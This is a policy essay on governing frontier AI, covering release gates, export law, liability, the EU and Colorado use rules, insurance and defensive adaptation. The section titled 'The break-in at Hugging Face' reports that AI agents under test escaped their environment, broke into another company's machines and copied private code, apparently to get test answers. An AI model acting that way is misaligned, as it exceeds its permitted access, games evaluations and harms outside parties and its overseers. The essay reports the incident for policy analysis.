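The Economist concludes that a permanent block is unworkable, and thinks that even a strong effort to hold back Chinese developers would delay them by a year at most. The lags described earlier also suggest that a long block would not work. If open-weight models reach the frontier's level after four to seven months, a 30-day review takes up between a seventh and a quarter of that time, and defenders can use those days to prepare. A year-long block would stop being useful before it ended, because would-be attackers could by then download a model of the same level.

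The editorial also argues that a long block would be harmful if it worked, because people adapt to AI best when it improves gradually. If regulators held back several generations of models, the few organisations with access would gain great power, and the eventual release would bring a sudden jump in capability. The frontier has been gaining 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so two years of withheld progress would reach the public as a jump of roughly 28 points, more than three times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

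This is a strong argument against withholding models while development continues, but it does not apply to slowing development itself. If nobody trains the better model, no group of insiders has it and no jump builds up. Staged release also reduces the problem if the first stage includes the organisations that would otherwise be the victims and the later stages follow soon. The Economist favours this approach but wants formal rules for it. Elected leaders would decide how much risk to accept and leave the testing to experts, perhaps through industry bodies under government supervision, as in finance and electric power.

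### Encryption controls in the 1990s

The United States has tried before to control who could get powerful software. In the 1990s it restricted exports of encryption software because criminals could use it to hide their messages. As Narayanan and Kapoor recount in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, it also proposed requiring a government backdoor in every such product, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive branch decisions eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption later made online shopping and banking possible.

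The export controls on encryption failed largely because encryption code is so easy to copy. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with the code of the RSA algorithm, and anyone who had it could run it on an ordinary computer without help from its author. Once the code was abroad, there was nobody the government could order to switch it off. The controls also weakened the protection available to honest users, who needed encryption at least as much as criminals did.

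Unlike encryption software, a model served from a data centre can be cut off from every user at once, because the weights stay on the company's machines. Anthropic did this in June. Leicht thinks governments will succeed in controlling AI where they failed with encryption, because AI depends on centralised infrastructure, large investments and the government's goodwill. An open-weight model is much more like encryption software, though it needs better hardware.

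However, people who use a hosted model never receive the model itself, which makes it easy to control in practice but awkward to control under export law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rules apply when someone "releases" a technology to a foreigner, typically by handing over source code, the instructions a programmer writes. Fable users see neither the weights nor the code, and regulators have treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

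The government could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its answers. But the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled programmer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. It would be odd to treat distillation more strictly. Rozenshtein adds that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to cover remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the existing rules already covered it.

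Another weakness of the letter was that it relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet applied to every foreign national. The legal technology company Legion LegalTech sued on June 23, and the government withdrew the order a week later. It is therefore much clearer that the government can switch off a hosted model in practice than that it has the legal right to do so.

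### The cost to liberty

Even a gate that works might give the government too much power. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest three marks of an extraordinary intervention, and want a stronger justification the more of them are present:

- It restricts people because of harm that officials expect, not harm that has happened.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools a criminal might misuse.
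- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

Narayanan and Kapoor were writing before the June order on Fable, but the order had all three marks. Anthropic knew of no jailbreak that had led to harm, the ban fell on the company and its customers, and the government issued it in a confidential letter without public consultation. Amodei's gate would avoid only the third, because Congress would have to create it. Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about voluntary testing before release, which they think could give defenders useful time.

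Opponents of government control mainly fear that it would escalate. They argue that a government trying to keep a capability away from criminals would soon have to restrict open-weight models too, and then approve each new release. They ask supporters to state in advance where they would stop. Amodei's four categories of risk partly answer this, but they limit the reasons for blocking a model and not the kinds of model a government could block.

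Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a less drastic response. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that left the information itself unrestricted and punished only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

Leicht is more concerned about who would hold the power. Governments have always tried to take control of technologies that threaten their monopoly on force, and Leicht expects them to do the same with AI. This can happen without a sinister plan, as officials react to an emergency, then reverse only part of what they did. The June executive order fits this pattern because it lets the head of an intelligence agency use classified tests to decide which models the order covers. Leicht warns that a government could also use advanced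 AI to monitor other developers, and so keep control for much longer than it could with earlier technologies.

Secrecy makes favouritism harder to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who approves the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or who delays a model that competes with one his family has invested in. These cases are hypothetical, but the administration did have a dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk in March, after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June ban. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* notes the concern that officials could use model reviews and export controls to discipline companies as well as to protect the public.

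The Economist observes that the government's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against a grudge toward Anthropic. But OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order. Without published criteria, nobody outside the government can tell whether the difference reflected the risks, the companies' willingness to cooperate, or politics.

Critics also argue that licensing would turn the leading developers into a cartel. These companies can afford long reviews, they can read a framework that newcomers cannot, and some of them are writing the scale that officials may use to judge jailbreaks of any company's models. The Economist's proposal for industry bodies would carry the same risk. The events of the summer give this argument only limited support, because the leading companies were the ones harmed. Anthropic lost its best models for more than two weeks, shortly after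 it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. A permanent system might have a different effect, since companies that object to an improvised rule may come to value a stable one that keeps out competitors.

### The case for a gate with legal limits

Leaving developers alone would also concentrate power. Amodei points to the East India Company and the Gilded Age as cases in which companies captured governments or took on some of their functions. He worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either companies or governments. Without government control over releases, Anthropic alone would have decided who could use Mythos 5 and on what terms. A release authority takes some of that power from the company but may simply give it to the president.

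Amodei also proposes that anyone facing government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. The June executive order could undermine this, because it lets officials use a new model for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company. A control that applies only at release also leaves the developer free to use the model internally, which would concentrate power in companies the most.

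Supporters can also question how extraordinary a gate would be. Drug regulators require tests before anyone has been harmed, even from companies that have done nothing wrong. Few people object, because the law sets out the process and a court can review the result. Narayanan and Kapoor's second criterion is also not met when the danger is the model's own behaviour. A company whose model breaks into another company's computers during a test is directly responsible in a way that the maker of a misused tool is not. Their criteria therefore count more heavily against a gate meant to stop criminals than against one meant to prevent a loss of control.

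The June episode also suggests that without a legal process, the government may improvise. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes a government with blunt tools such as export controls but no standard way to evaluate a model or respond in proportion. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, but with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule them. Just Security argues that a mandatory system would need a basis in existing or new law.

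The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed attempt so far. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the commerce secretary could restrict a model after finding an imminent risk that it would contribute to 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order. The power would cover training and internal use as well as release, which would close one of the gaps that became clear over the summer.

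The bill would probably have prevented the Fable ban if Anthropic's account is accurate. For a cyberweapon, the risk has to come from help that is "not otherwise publicly available", and several public models could give the same help. If Sacks's account is accurate, the secretary could have acted but would have had to put the reasons in writing.

The bill's definition of a frontier model is a weakness because it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company had released in 2026 used fewer. Officials could raise the threshold by regulation, but the bill's summary lists no power to lower it. If a model below the threshold were dangerous, the government would have to rely on the tools it used in June.

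Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Democrats then won majorities in both chambers. Lau and colleagues report that the new majority is eager to use its oversight powers, but that nobody yet knows what it will do about AI.

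## Rules on use, liability for harm, and what they miss

A release gate applies before the public can use a model, but most law affecting AI applies later, such as when a bank uses a model to assess loans or a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice. Use rules set duties for particular applications of AI, such as hiring, medicine or making deepfakes. Liability makes people and companies pay for harm they cause, usually when they have failed to take reasonable care. Together, use rules and liability form the legal half of overseeing AI's effects.

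### Use rules in Europe and Colorado

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people do with them, although it has separate rules for general-purpose models, based partly on a compute threshold. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must manage risks, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and monitor the system after selling it. For some other systems, companies only have to tell people that they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. The Act gives companies no new duties for most software. A company that breaks one of the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

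An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on July 27, 2026 and delayed the high-risk rules, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) sets out most of the current dates:

| Tier | Examples | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | social scoring | February 2025 |
| New bans | AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | December 2, 2026 |
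| Transparency duties | deepfakes | August 2, 2026 (some duties from December 2 for systems already on sale) |
| High-risk uses | hiring, education, critical infrastructure | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2026) |
| High-risk products | lifts, toys | August 2, 2028 (originally August 2027) |

The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* notes that the duty to label AI-written text seems to cover only text that no human has reviewed or edited, so a quick review by an editor may be enough to avoid it.

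The delay also has a lasting effect, because the high-risk rules generally don't apply to systems already on the market. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, says that a hiring system sold before December 2, 2027 may stay outside the Act indefinitely unless someone substantially alters the system. Vendors therefore have a reason to sell risky products early and change them as little as possible. Systems meant for public authorities, however, have to comply by August 2030.

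Colorado had similar trouble. In 2024 it passed the first broad US state law on the use of AI in important decisions, which required companies to assess the impact of their systems and manage the risks. The legislature postponed its start date twice. According to lockestep1776 in *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine*, the developer xAI sued to block the law in April 2026, and the Justice Department intervened. The governor signed a narrower replacement in May, before the original took effect.

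The new law starts on January 1, 2027. It covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, loans, insurance, healthcare or essential government services. Suppose a landlord's software leads to the rejection of a tenant. As National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) explains, the landlord must have announced in advance that an automated system would play a part. Within 30 days of the rejection, the landlord must describe in plain language what the software did and which personal data it used. The tenant can correct wrong data and ask for a review by a trained person who can overrule the software. The software's developer must tell the landlord what the product is for, what kinds of data it learned from and where it is known to fail. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, so the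 tenant can't sue under it.

Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* expects many companies to continue the risk management that the new law no longer requires, because it will help them show in court that they took reasonable care. The EU and Colorado adopted their main use rules in 2024, but by early December 2026 neither the EU's high-risk rules nor Colorado's had begun to apply. People who doubt that direct control is feasible often offer use rules as the practical alternative, but these also meet political resistance and take years to come into force.

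### Why regulate the use

The main argument for use rules is that harm depends on context. A model that summarises job applications does little damage if a recruiter also reads the applications, but may do a lot if an employer rejects people because of the summary. The developer often can't know which will happen. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) therefore recommends that regulators target use cases and impact. It also warns that existing rules grew up around predictive AI, and that generative models differ in how developers train them, what they produce and how many companies stand between developer and user. A credit-scoring program has one job, and an auditor can check its results. A general-purpose model may do thousands of jobs for businesses that know nothing about its training. Use rules therefore work better if developers have to pass information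 to those businesses, as Colorado requires.

Existing regulators also know their sectors. A medical regulator has experience weighing missed tumours against false alarms, and a bank supervisor knows how lenders discriminate. A new AI agency would have to learn both. Sector regulators can be slow, though. Amodei worries more that they will hold back useful applications than that they will miss important risks. He points out that drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he expects AI to greatly increase the number of drugs entering it.

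Use rules also apply no matter who built the model. Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) defines the technology as anything that processes personal data and computes a prediction, score, ranking or similar output. An employer in Denver has the same duties whether the software runs on an American model or a Chinese open-weight one, and whether training took 10^26 FLOP or a thousandth of that. Algorithmic progress steadily weakens a compute threshold but doesn't weaken a rule like this. If capabilities spread as fast as recent experience suggests, this is the best argument for use rules.

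Some critics think lawmakers should not single out AI even in rules on its use. AEI's *The Risks of AI Specific Liability Regimes* argues that extra penalties for using AI discourage people from adopting it and favour large organisations over start-ups and charities. If a landlord rejects tenants unfairly, the harm is the same whether the decision was made with AI or a spreadsheet. But a tenant may find it harder to learn why an AI system rejected the application, which is a reason for at least the disclosure duties.

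### How the prospect of paying changes conduct

Tort law is the body of law that lets people sue others for harming them, even without a contract. Most tort claims over AI accidents would rest on negligence, for which the claimant has to prove four things:

- The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care. As an article in Lawfare explains, everyone owes this duty to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk.
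- The defendant breached the duty by leaving out a precaution that a reasonable person would have taken.
- The breach caused the harm, meaning that the harm would not otherwise have happened and was a foreseeable kind of result.
- The claimant suffered a loss that the law recognises, mainly bodily injury or damage to property.

To decide whether there was a breach, courts consider how foreseeable the risk was, how grave the harm could be and how burdensome the safeguards were, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the same idea as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

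B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the loss and P is how much the precaution lowers the probability of that loss. Suppose a company could spend $2 million a year on tests that cut the yearly chance of a $500 million accident from 2% to 1%. The tests would reduce the expected loss by $5 million, so a court would probably find the company negligent if it skipped them. A company that expects to pay for its accidents has a reason to run the tests long before any court is involved, and no official has to know that the tests exist.

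Judge Glock (Judge is a first name), the Manhattan Institute's research director, would rely mainly on tort liability instead of a new AI regulator. In Townhall's *Here’s What a Conservative Approach to AI Regulation Could Look Like* (2026), Glock says that tort law is one of the main ways Americans have regulated new technology, and that a company that brings down a power plant should have to pay for it.

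Voluntary standards can make it clearer what a company could be sued for failing to do. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that US courts ask what practice is reasonable, which may be stricter than what is common in the industry. If a company ignored the federal government's voluntary framework for managing AI risks, a claimant could cite the framework in court, and the company might not escape liability by showing that its competitors ignored it too.

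Negligence fits AI agents less well. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if agents can harm outsiders even when everyone takes reasonable care. Those outsiders would get no compensation under negligence. The usual alternative is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would instead extend negligence with a "malfunction doctrine" similar to one in product liability law, which lets a jury infer a defect from how a product failed, without evidence of exactly what went wrong inside. This would help claimants in AI cases a good deal, because even the developer often can't say which part of training made a model misbehave.

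Lawyers also disagree about whether courts can regulate AI through liability. The AI policy group Fathom imagines a juror who has to decide whether a developer chose reasonable tests ten years earlier. By then the field will have changed so much that companies will learn little from the verdict about what they should do next. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas thinks it is too early to rely on tort law for AI and wants a federal moratorium to prevent a patchwork of state liability rules. The policy group LawAI replies that Frazier understates the limits of federal regulation, and considers liability the most suitable tool for many AI risks. Late verdicts do give companies poor guidance, but a company that can't predict the exact standard still knows that careless work may be expensive, and it can act on that today.

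*November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) describes seven product liability suits that users and their families have already brought against OpenAI, all in a single month, over psychological harm they blame on ChatGPT. In *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*, Nonnecke (2026) welcomes such suits but points out that they provide a remedy only after a child has suffered. Nonnecke wants Congress to write a duty of care for chatbots into law, as it did with safety standards for cars and other consumer products.

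### California's attempt to write the duty down

California came close to doing this for frontier models in 2024. SB 1047, a bill from state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. According to Lawfare, it described a duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage, or something comparable.

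Much of the debate was about whether the state should act before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic at first wanted penalties for companies whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, and opposed state enforcement of safety standards before any harm. Amodei has since explained his mixed feelings about the bill. Under the company's own safety policy, he found that minor requirements could take up 95% of the compliance work while some of the biggest risks were left out. Changing a law is much harder than rewriting a voluntary company policy.

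Another dispute concerned liability to bystanders. A reader of the newsletter Hyperdimensional argued that sceptics of the bill seemed to want an injured bystander to bear the cost even when the developer had been careless. Unlike someone who buys an AI product, a bystander has no contract and cannot negotiate terms or go elsewhere.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models for their size and cost, without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings, and that smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. The first objection is an argument for regulating use, which is a good argument when applied to software used in hiring but a weaker one for the harms that SB 1047 addressed. If a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the setting its developer intended it for provides little protection.

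The veto left ordinary negligence law in place, and Lawfare notes that courts can hear negligence claims against developers without new legislation. But the veto blocked the bill's specific duties and the state's power to enforce them. California enacted part of this in 2025 with SB 53, which requires safety plans and incident reports but creates no new duty of care. New York and Illinois followed with their own transparency laws. thezvi suspects that the documents these laws require are easy to game, pointing out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate policy of its own.

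### Harm that a lawsuit cannot put right

Liability deters a defendant only up to the amount it can lose. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets could spend $100 million a year on a safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. The safeguard would save society an expected $500 million a year, but it would save the developer at most $20 million, because the developer can't lose more than its $20 billion in assets. A developer that considered only its own money would not pay for the safeguard.

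The largest companies have much more to lose. According to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*, Anthropic's planned share offering could value it at about $1.4 trillion. A company of this size has a strong financial reason to prevent a $500 billion disaster. But US regulators value a life at roughly $13 million when assessing safety rules, so a disaster that killed a million people would count as a loss of about $13 trillion, some nine times that valuation. Liability on that scale would bankrupt the company and leave most of the victims without compensation.

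Victims also have to show who harmed them. If only one in five could do so, running $2 million of tests would save the company in the first example an expected $1 million, so it would no longer have a financial reason to run them. AI could make proof harder, because many models can write the same phishing email and the email may not show which one wrote it. Even a victim who identifies the model must prove that it made a difference. If other models could have written the same attack code, as Anthropic found with the jailbreak behind the June ban on Fable 5, the developer could argue that the criminal would have succeeded anyway.

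Money can't undo some harms, such as a death, the release of a pathogen, or intimate deepfakes that strangers have already copied. A court can order a company to compensate a family for a death and to change its product, but compensation protects people from such harms only if the prospect of paying it makes someone take care beforehand.

Some users and developers are beyond the law's reach. A ransomware gang in a country that doesn't extradite its citizens has little to fear from an American judgment, and the same is true of a foreign developer with no American assets, even if its published weights made the attack possible. Courts could still hold companies within their jurisdiction liable, such as a cloud provider that rented computers to the gang, if they ignored clear signs of abuse. But someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on private hardware doesn't need such a company.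 Rules on use guide employers, hospitals and banks, which want to stay within the law, but they too do little about people who have already decided to break it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models caused harm before they had any outside users. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, with some of their safeguards reduced, when hundreds of agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find answers to the test. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that an internal research model drove most of the activity and that GPT-5.6 Sol took part. Between July 11 and 13, the agents gained access to dozens of Hugging Face machines and copied four private collections of code.

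ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that Hugging Face warned of a breach that had exposed its internal datasets and user credentials several days before the source was publicly known. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, told Hugging Face the next day and made the incident public on July 21. OpenAI said none of its own customers' data had been affected.

Probably no AI law required OpenAI to report this. California's SB 53 was in force and sets a 15-day deadline, but its definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. Its compute threshold was a further obstacle, as Anthropic's Sam McCandlish pointed out. New York's 72-hour deadline does not apply until January 2027. The EU's duty to report serious incidents concerns models on its market, and the main model here was internal. Hugging Face's duties were clearer. Under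 EU data protection law, for example, a company that suffers a breach of personal data normally has 72 hours to tell the authorities.

OpenAI would have met either state's deadline, since it publicly disclosed the incident two days after noticing it. But such deadlines generally start when a company learns of an incident, and OpenAI didn't notice this one until six days after the agents' last reported activity. A duty to monitor test systems might have helped, but a shorter deadline would not have.

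Liability law was of little use either. Glock holds that there is no tort case without actual damages. Hugging Face presumably spent money on investigation and repairs, so it may have had a small claim, but Amodei describes the economic damage as minimal. Tort law mostly disregards near misses, even though a near miss may be the last chance to correct a dangerous practice before it does serious harm.

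Courts can't make a developer pay for an uninsurable catastrophe, so an essay in the magazine Noema proposes making it pay for creating the risk of one when its system causes a smaller, related harm. Suppose an accident does $5 million of damage, and one in every 1,000 such accidents would do $500 billion. Each accident then carries an expected catastrophic loss of $500 million, which the court would add to the damages. The developer would have to take the larger danger into account while it still had money to lose. But nobody can estimate such odds with much confidence. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual loss, and here they would be 100 times the loss. The proposal would probably need legislation, and it wouldn't help if the first accident were the catastrophe.

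### Insurance, incident reports and rules inside the company

Compulsory insurance would give victims someone to collect from and make developers pay for carelessness before it caused harm. If a developer had to insure itself for $50 billion against a disaster with a yearly probability of 0.2%, the annual premium would be at least $100 million. Halving the risk would save the developer $50 million a year, if the insurer could detect the reduction. British motor insurers jointly compensate the victims of uninsured drivers, and AI insurers could run a similar fund for people who can't identify the model that harmed them.

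However, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US regulators on November 10 that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to underwrite. If so, a law requiring full cover would amount to a ban, because no developer could buy the policy. Lawmakers could instead require cover up to a limit, as the United States does for nuclear power stations, whose operators also contribute to a shared pool. The public would still bear any losses above the limit.

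Incident reporting is cheaper, and it can pick up near misses that courts ignore. Anthropic and Meta had break-ins similar to OpenAI's, so an early report from any of the three could have warned the others to check their test systems. Lockestep1776 observes that a developer covered by both state laws will have to meet New York's 72-hour deadline, which in practice makes it the standard for Californian companies too. But a frank report can become evidence in a lawsuit, which gives companies a reason to decide that an event was too minor to report. American aviation regulators address this problem by sparing pilots some penalties if they promptly report their own mistakes, and an AI law could do something similar for near misses.

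Neither reply prevents the first accident. To prevent it, the law has to apply inside the company. Amodei proposed in November that developers assess a frontier model's behaviour, monitoring and security whenever they begin to train it or use it internally. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he would also let regulators block training or internal uses that pose an unacceptable risk.

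Some of these duties are still oversight of effects. A rule that developers must isolate dangerous tests and watch them closely resembles the safety rules for a virus laboratory, which allow any experiment the laboratory can contain. A duty to report escapes, or to compensate anyone they harm, also leaves developers free to build what they like. A power to forbid the training or internal use of a model is direct control. A strict containment rule can also become direct control in practice. If nobody knows how to contain a very capable model, the rule forbids testing it, even if legislators did not intend a ban.

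### A consumer-protection suit to halt development

Four nonprofits are trying to use the law on harmful business practices to impose direct controls on AI development. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court. They rely on California's unfair competition law, a common basis for consumer claims. Athrappully reports that the nonprofits accuse the companies of violating state policy on the safe development of frontier AI, on public nuisances and on unauthorised access to computers. They also cite a California law that prevents developers from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously.

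The nonprofits want the court to stop the five companies immediately from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best current models. Such an order would avoid a basic weakness of liability, because a court can forbid a dangerous practice before it causes a loss large enough to bankrupt the defendant. But private plaintiffs under this law must show that they themselves have lost money or property. The judge would also have to define "more capable", though researchers can't yet measure capability precisely. And the order would leave every other developer free to continue. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* notes that the complaint relies partly on warnings from the companies' own leaders. If those warnings help the nonprofits win, executives may become less willing to discuss the dangers in public.

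State governments have asked for similar orders. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states sued in October, claiming that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order that would stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. The states sued over injuries to particular people, but the limits they want on development would affect everyone OpenAI serves.

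Amodei wants legislation to set such limits without replacing lawsuits, so a company that complied with the new rules could still be sued. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he rejects the idea that liability is enough to ensure safety. thezvi agrees, arguing that liability alone doesn't give companies the right incentives. For catastrophes, the arithmetic above supports them both, since a developer can't lose more than it has. Glock's reliance on tort law is more convincing for ordinary accidents, where the victim can identify the company and the company can pay. But Amodei would make companies pay only when they fail to take reasonable care, so if an agent escaped from a developer that took every reasonable precaution, its victims would bear the loss.

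## Building defences before a capability spreads

The practical side of overseeing AI's effects is building defences, such as repairing software before criminals attack it, checking orders for synthetic DNA, and keeping backup power in hospitals. These defences work no matter who built the model, and they can stop people whom courts can't reach. But they take time to build, so a government that relies on them needs to know how long it has before a capability spreads.

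### Three places to interrupt an attack

Bernardi and colleagues sort adaptation measures by when they interrupt the harm. Avoidance makes a harmful use of AI harder or less attractive. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy reduces the damage if it succeeds. None of these measures changes the AI model.

Suppose a terrorist group with few skilled hackers plans to use an AI model to attack a power grid. Governments can discourage the attempt by agreeing to trace and prosecute such groups across borders. The grid operator can defend itself by using AI to find and repair flaws in its software, and by sharing signs of an intrusion with other operators. If the attack succeeds, hospitals with generators can keep working, engineers who have rehearsed a restart can restore power sooner, and a compensation scheme can spread the cost.

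These measures multiply each other's effect:

expected yearly damage = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

If attackers make 20 attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of success, and each success does $500 million of damage, the expected damage is $1 billion a year. Three measures that each halve one of these numbers would together cut it to $125 million, an eighth of the original. The reduction would be smaller if one event defeated several measures at once, for instance if a power cut also disabled the telephones that engineers need to restore power.

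Bernardi and colleagues expect some adaptation without planning, but not enough. For example, pedestrian deaths in Britain fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, and societies took decades to act on the dangers of smoking. The researchers therefore define resilience as the capacity to repeatedly identify a threat, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it works.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

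Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI policy should centre on resilience. They reject nonproliferation, which tries to limit how many people and organisations can get powerful AI, mainly because it is brittle. If someone steals a model's weights or finds a much cheaper way to train one, the restriction fails all at once, and a society that relied on it has few other defences. They also argue that depending on a handful of models would spread those models' weaknesses, much as the dominance of Microsoft Windows helped computer worms spread in the 2000s.

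They would put defences where attacks do their damage. For example, the best protection against phishing is software that filters email and blocks malicious websites, and it works equally well whether a person or an AI wrote the message. In their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they note that early internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage and that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. The response was better operating systems, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, with no restriction on who could own a computer. Defenders also had free access to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human can match, yet they became mainly a defensive tool.

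Toner agrees that dangerous capabilities will spread, but criticises supporters of open models who end the argument there, because the danger remains. Toner would instead treat the delay before a capability spreads as an adaptation buffer and use it to prepare. Developers can lengthen the buffer by temporarily holding a capability back, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the capability, so that defenders start work before it exists. Toner supports both, but does not support trying indefinitely to prevent everyone from obtaining a fixed capability, which would require restricting ever smaller developers.

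### Testing whether a defence is in time

Suppose a capability becomes widely available L months after it first appears at the frontier, and the defence against it takes D months to build. If defenders start when the capability appears, they are in time only if

D < L

If a forecast lets them start w months earlier, the condition becomes D < L + w.

Open-weight models have recently taken four to seven months to catch up in hacking. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took about two weeks to repair on average, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*, but a repair protects only the machines that install it. Suppose the capability spreads after four months and the repair is ready after two weeks. If half of the remaining machines install the repair each month, about 9% are still exposed when the capability spreads. If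 it takes six months for half of them to install it, about 67% are. Publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, so machines without it may be at risk within days.

Biological defences usually take longer. Suppose a model can guide an amateur through making a known pathogen, and equally capable models become widely available seven months later. If a law requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders takes 24 months to pass and enforce, it will come 17 months too late unless a forecast prompts work on it at least 17 months before the capability appears. OpenAI gave such a warning in early 2025, when it reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Toner took this as the start of the buffer. A two-year programme that began then would be ready in early 2027.

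A pathogen also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, which may give defenders more time than the spread of the model alone would suggest.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The largest attempt so far to use a buffer began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but offered it only to selected organisations. They would use it to secure important software in a programme called Project Glasswing. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) calls this approach differential access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for its models. Nine weeks later, it publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards.

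Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two abilities an attacker needs, finding a flaw and writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw). Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. Defenders who had planned by the trend would have expected this capability around November, so they lost about as much time as the whole buffer usually provides.

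The improvement in finding flaws is less certain. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing probably also sharply increased spending on the search, so an older model with the same budget might have found many of them. In curl, a heavily tested program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that it finds flaws better than other models. Epoch AI thinks the model's clearer advantages are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. If so, restricting the model gave defenders a lead mainly in writing exploits.

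Defenders have found flaws much faster than they have repaired them. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes the company's figures for open-source software in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
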